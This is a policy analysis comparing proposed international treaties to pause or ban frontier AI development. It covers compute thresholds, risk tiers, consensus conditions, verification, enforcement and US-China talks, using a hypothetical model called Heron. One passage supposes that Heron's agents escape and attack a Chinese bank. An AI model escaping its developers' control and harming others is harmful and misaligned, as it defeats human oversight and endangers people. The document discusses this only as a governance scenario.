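Scholefield and colleagues give no number for the computing threshold in their proposed treaty, leaving national AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, to set and revise it. These institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit each developer's security and management. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

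The proposal doesn't make clear what happens when the institutes have too little information to judge a model's risk. It says they "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires states to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. If their only evidence were Heron's unclear trial with novices, they could neither be convinced that Heron is safe nor determine that it is dangerous. Work on Heron would stop until there was better evidence if the developer had to convince them, but would continue if a pause required a finding of danger. A treaty would need to specify which rule applies, and negotiators would probably argue about that provision more than any other.

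The institutes might also disagree. When the paper appeared in March 2025, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The Chinese government would then have to trust an American institute's judgment of Heron, and the American government would face the same problem with Heron's Chinese rivals.

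### A ban inside a framework convention

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, propose sorting AI systems into four tiers by their risk to global safety. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems with higher but still tolerable risk, and nobody could build those with unacceptable risk.

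Suppose governments let licensed companies build a system only if its chance of causing a global catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year, which the authors cite as a typical limit for severe core damage in nuclear plants. Suppose also that experts put the risk of a proposed model, Heron, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Where scientists disagree, the authors want regulators to rely on the most conservative estimates in a reasonable range. Regulators would therefore use the 1 in 1,000 estimate, and the company could not build Heron. If further research lowered the highest reasonable estimate to 1 in 20,000, the company could get a licence even if the model had not changed. The top tier, where development is prohibited, is meant for unsafe systems, but under this rule a lack of information can be enough to put a system there.

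The ban would be in the protocol, which governments would negotiate and sign separately from the convention. A government could join the convention and announce that it had signed an AI treaty without ever accepting the ban. Under the Antarctic minerals convention, states could not apply for exploration permits until the liability protocol was in force for them. AI developers would face no comparable restriction while governments negotiated the safety protocol.

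Miotti's draft would start the ban immediately but might make it hard to end. Only an international agency could lift the moratorium based on safety evidence, and the draft only requires the parties to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. If the negotiations failed, there would be no agency to consider the evidence. The ban also covers the use of existing systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so people would lose access to models that the MIRI draft would let them keep.

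### Scientific consensus and public support

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the statement's supporters when it was published that October. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without broad public consent, which explains the condition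 about public buy-in.

The statement doesn't define either condition. A government could measure scientific consensus with a survey, but it would have to decide whom to ask. Suppose it asks 1,200 researchers who work for AI developers and 800 who do not. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second think that superintelligence would be safe, then 74% of all the respondents think so. A rule requiring two-thirds agreement would lift the ban if the government counted all the researchers, but not if it counted only those who don't work for developers.

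It would also have to define "safely". Suppose nine in ten experts put the chance of disaster at 1% and the rest put it at 20%. Even with that much consensus, the average estimate would be 2.9%, and the dissenters might know something the others don't. Experts currently agree much less than that. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

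Public support is easier to poll, though the result depends on the question and on who answers it. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. That is good evidence of support for a ban, but it doesn't show what level of support should end one. There could also be a worldwide majority despite a great deal of opposition. China and India have about 35% of the world's people, so if 90% of them approved, the global figure would reach 60% even if only 44% of people elsewhere did.

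The statement names no body to make these findings, so nobody has formal power to block them. A treaty would have to create such a body. Governments on the UN's climate panel approve the summary of each report line by line and by consensus. A similar panel on AI would let any member delay a finding that superintelligence was safe. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could reject the finding even if every scientist agreed with it. A survey with a fixed pass mark would avoid these vetoes but give a lot of power to whoever chose the sample.

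### Objections to a ban and the authors' replies

Critics doubt that anyone could verify such a treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can track and inspect the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training requires, with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. This is a reasonable answer for large data centres but a less convincing one for the ban on research, since a few people can work out a better algorithm without many chips. Scher and colleagues point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and suggest interviewing them. They also admit that a secret state project could defeat the agreement, and that governments might one day have to weigh that danger against that of abandoning the ban.

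A second problem is that countries outside the treaty could overtake its members. MIRI proposes denying them AI chips and chip-making equipment, and offering them security and access to AI if they join. If that failed, the draft would let members take "protective actions" against any country, whether or not it had joined. These would start with sanctions and could extend, as a last resort, to sabotage and air strikes on data centres. This threat might deter a small country, but it would be much less credible against a nuclear-armed one. A strike based on mistaken intelligence could also hit a data centre that was only serving customers, and start a war.

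The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would control who may train new models, and states would monitor researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up in control of the first superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards. Their argument is stronger the closer superintelligence is. Two governments with vetoes may well be preferable to one chief executive if it is two years away, but if present methods will never produce it, the world would accept the surveillance for little benefit. The CIGI proposal would concentrate power differently, by giving one laboratory the most powerful systems. Scholefield and colleagues avoid this by refusing to exempt an international laboratory from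 their rules.

Finally, a ban would delay useful technology. Suppose more advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year and a treaty delayed it by ten years. The delay would then lead to 100 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues say that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. That is an expected loss of about 800 million of the people now alive, so the delay would save lives on balance if researchers used it to remove more than an eighth of the risk. If the chance of extinction were only 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million, and the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the whole risk. Counting future generations would make the case for the treaty much stronger. MIRI's researchers concede that their plan would give up benefits and impose costs on industry, but they stress that people could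 keep using today's models.

Scher and colleagues think a shorter pause of five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. They oppose delaying the ban because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. They also doubt that AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves, since the systems best able to do it would be the ones people had most reason to distrust.

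Other researchers think that no treaty is achievable for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, expect short-term progress to consist of declarations and other non-binding agreements, which might lead to stronger ones.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but it does not require AI to be shown safe before it is developed. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and have measures for assessing and reducing risks. Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with those values, but it may decide against one.

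The convention would do little about Heron. It generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that it could apply to frontier model development, but each country can decide how to apply it to private companies. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

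The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but a year later no signatory had ratified it. Even a convention with such light requirements can take a long time to bind anyone. That is a bad sign for treaties that would end profitable work, although a government that saw AI as an urgent danger might move faster to ratify a treaty that addressed the danger.

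### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to these proposals, are now discussing AI directly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on 26 September that they would hold talks by November. Statements from both sides, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China calls the subject AI, and the White House calls it "super intelligence", which the Trump administration uses to mean AI in general.

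On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November. The results announced before that meeting were a forum, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and a plan to compare testing methods. None of these obliges either country to delay a model. The Straits Times also notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

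An incident channel, similar to the secure channels in the second stage of MIRI's path, could still be useful. If Heron's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, American officials could use it to explain that the attack was an accident before China treated it as an act of war. Common testing methods would also help with a treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, in which each country would have to rely on the other's tests. But governments can exchange methods for years without agreeing on which test results should stop a model.

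### Which states a treaty could not do without

Scher and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues both consider the United States and China indispensable. That is fewer than the nine states whose ratification the Antarctic minerals convention needed, but each would have to give up more. To ratify such a treaty, an American president would normally need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The MIRI draft's chip controls would also depend on the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

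Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first, but they do not say who would be in it. Miotti's draft would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it. If those countries were Malta and Fiji, it would stop frontier training only if a developer was working in one of them. An easy entry rule would still let the parties start meeting and building an inspectorate while larger countries decided whether to join.

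A treaty between only the United States and China would achieve much more than an American pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. These are rough guesses, but two years would be long enough to run many of the tests a regulator would want for Heron.

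Countries without frontier developers could instead use access to their markets as leverage. Under a plan by Robert Trager and others, described by Scholefield and colleagues, an international body would certify countries that meet common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Suppose the EU, Britain and Japan agreed to admit no model until their institutes had enough information about it. Heron's American developer would probably submit to the tests to avoid losing so many customers. In the meantime, it could still train Heron, let its own agents use the model, and sell it to customers elsewhere.
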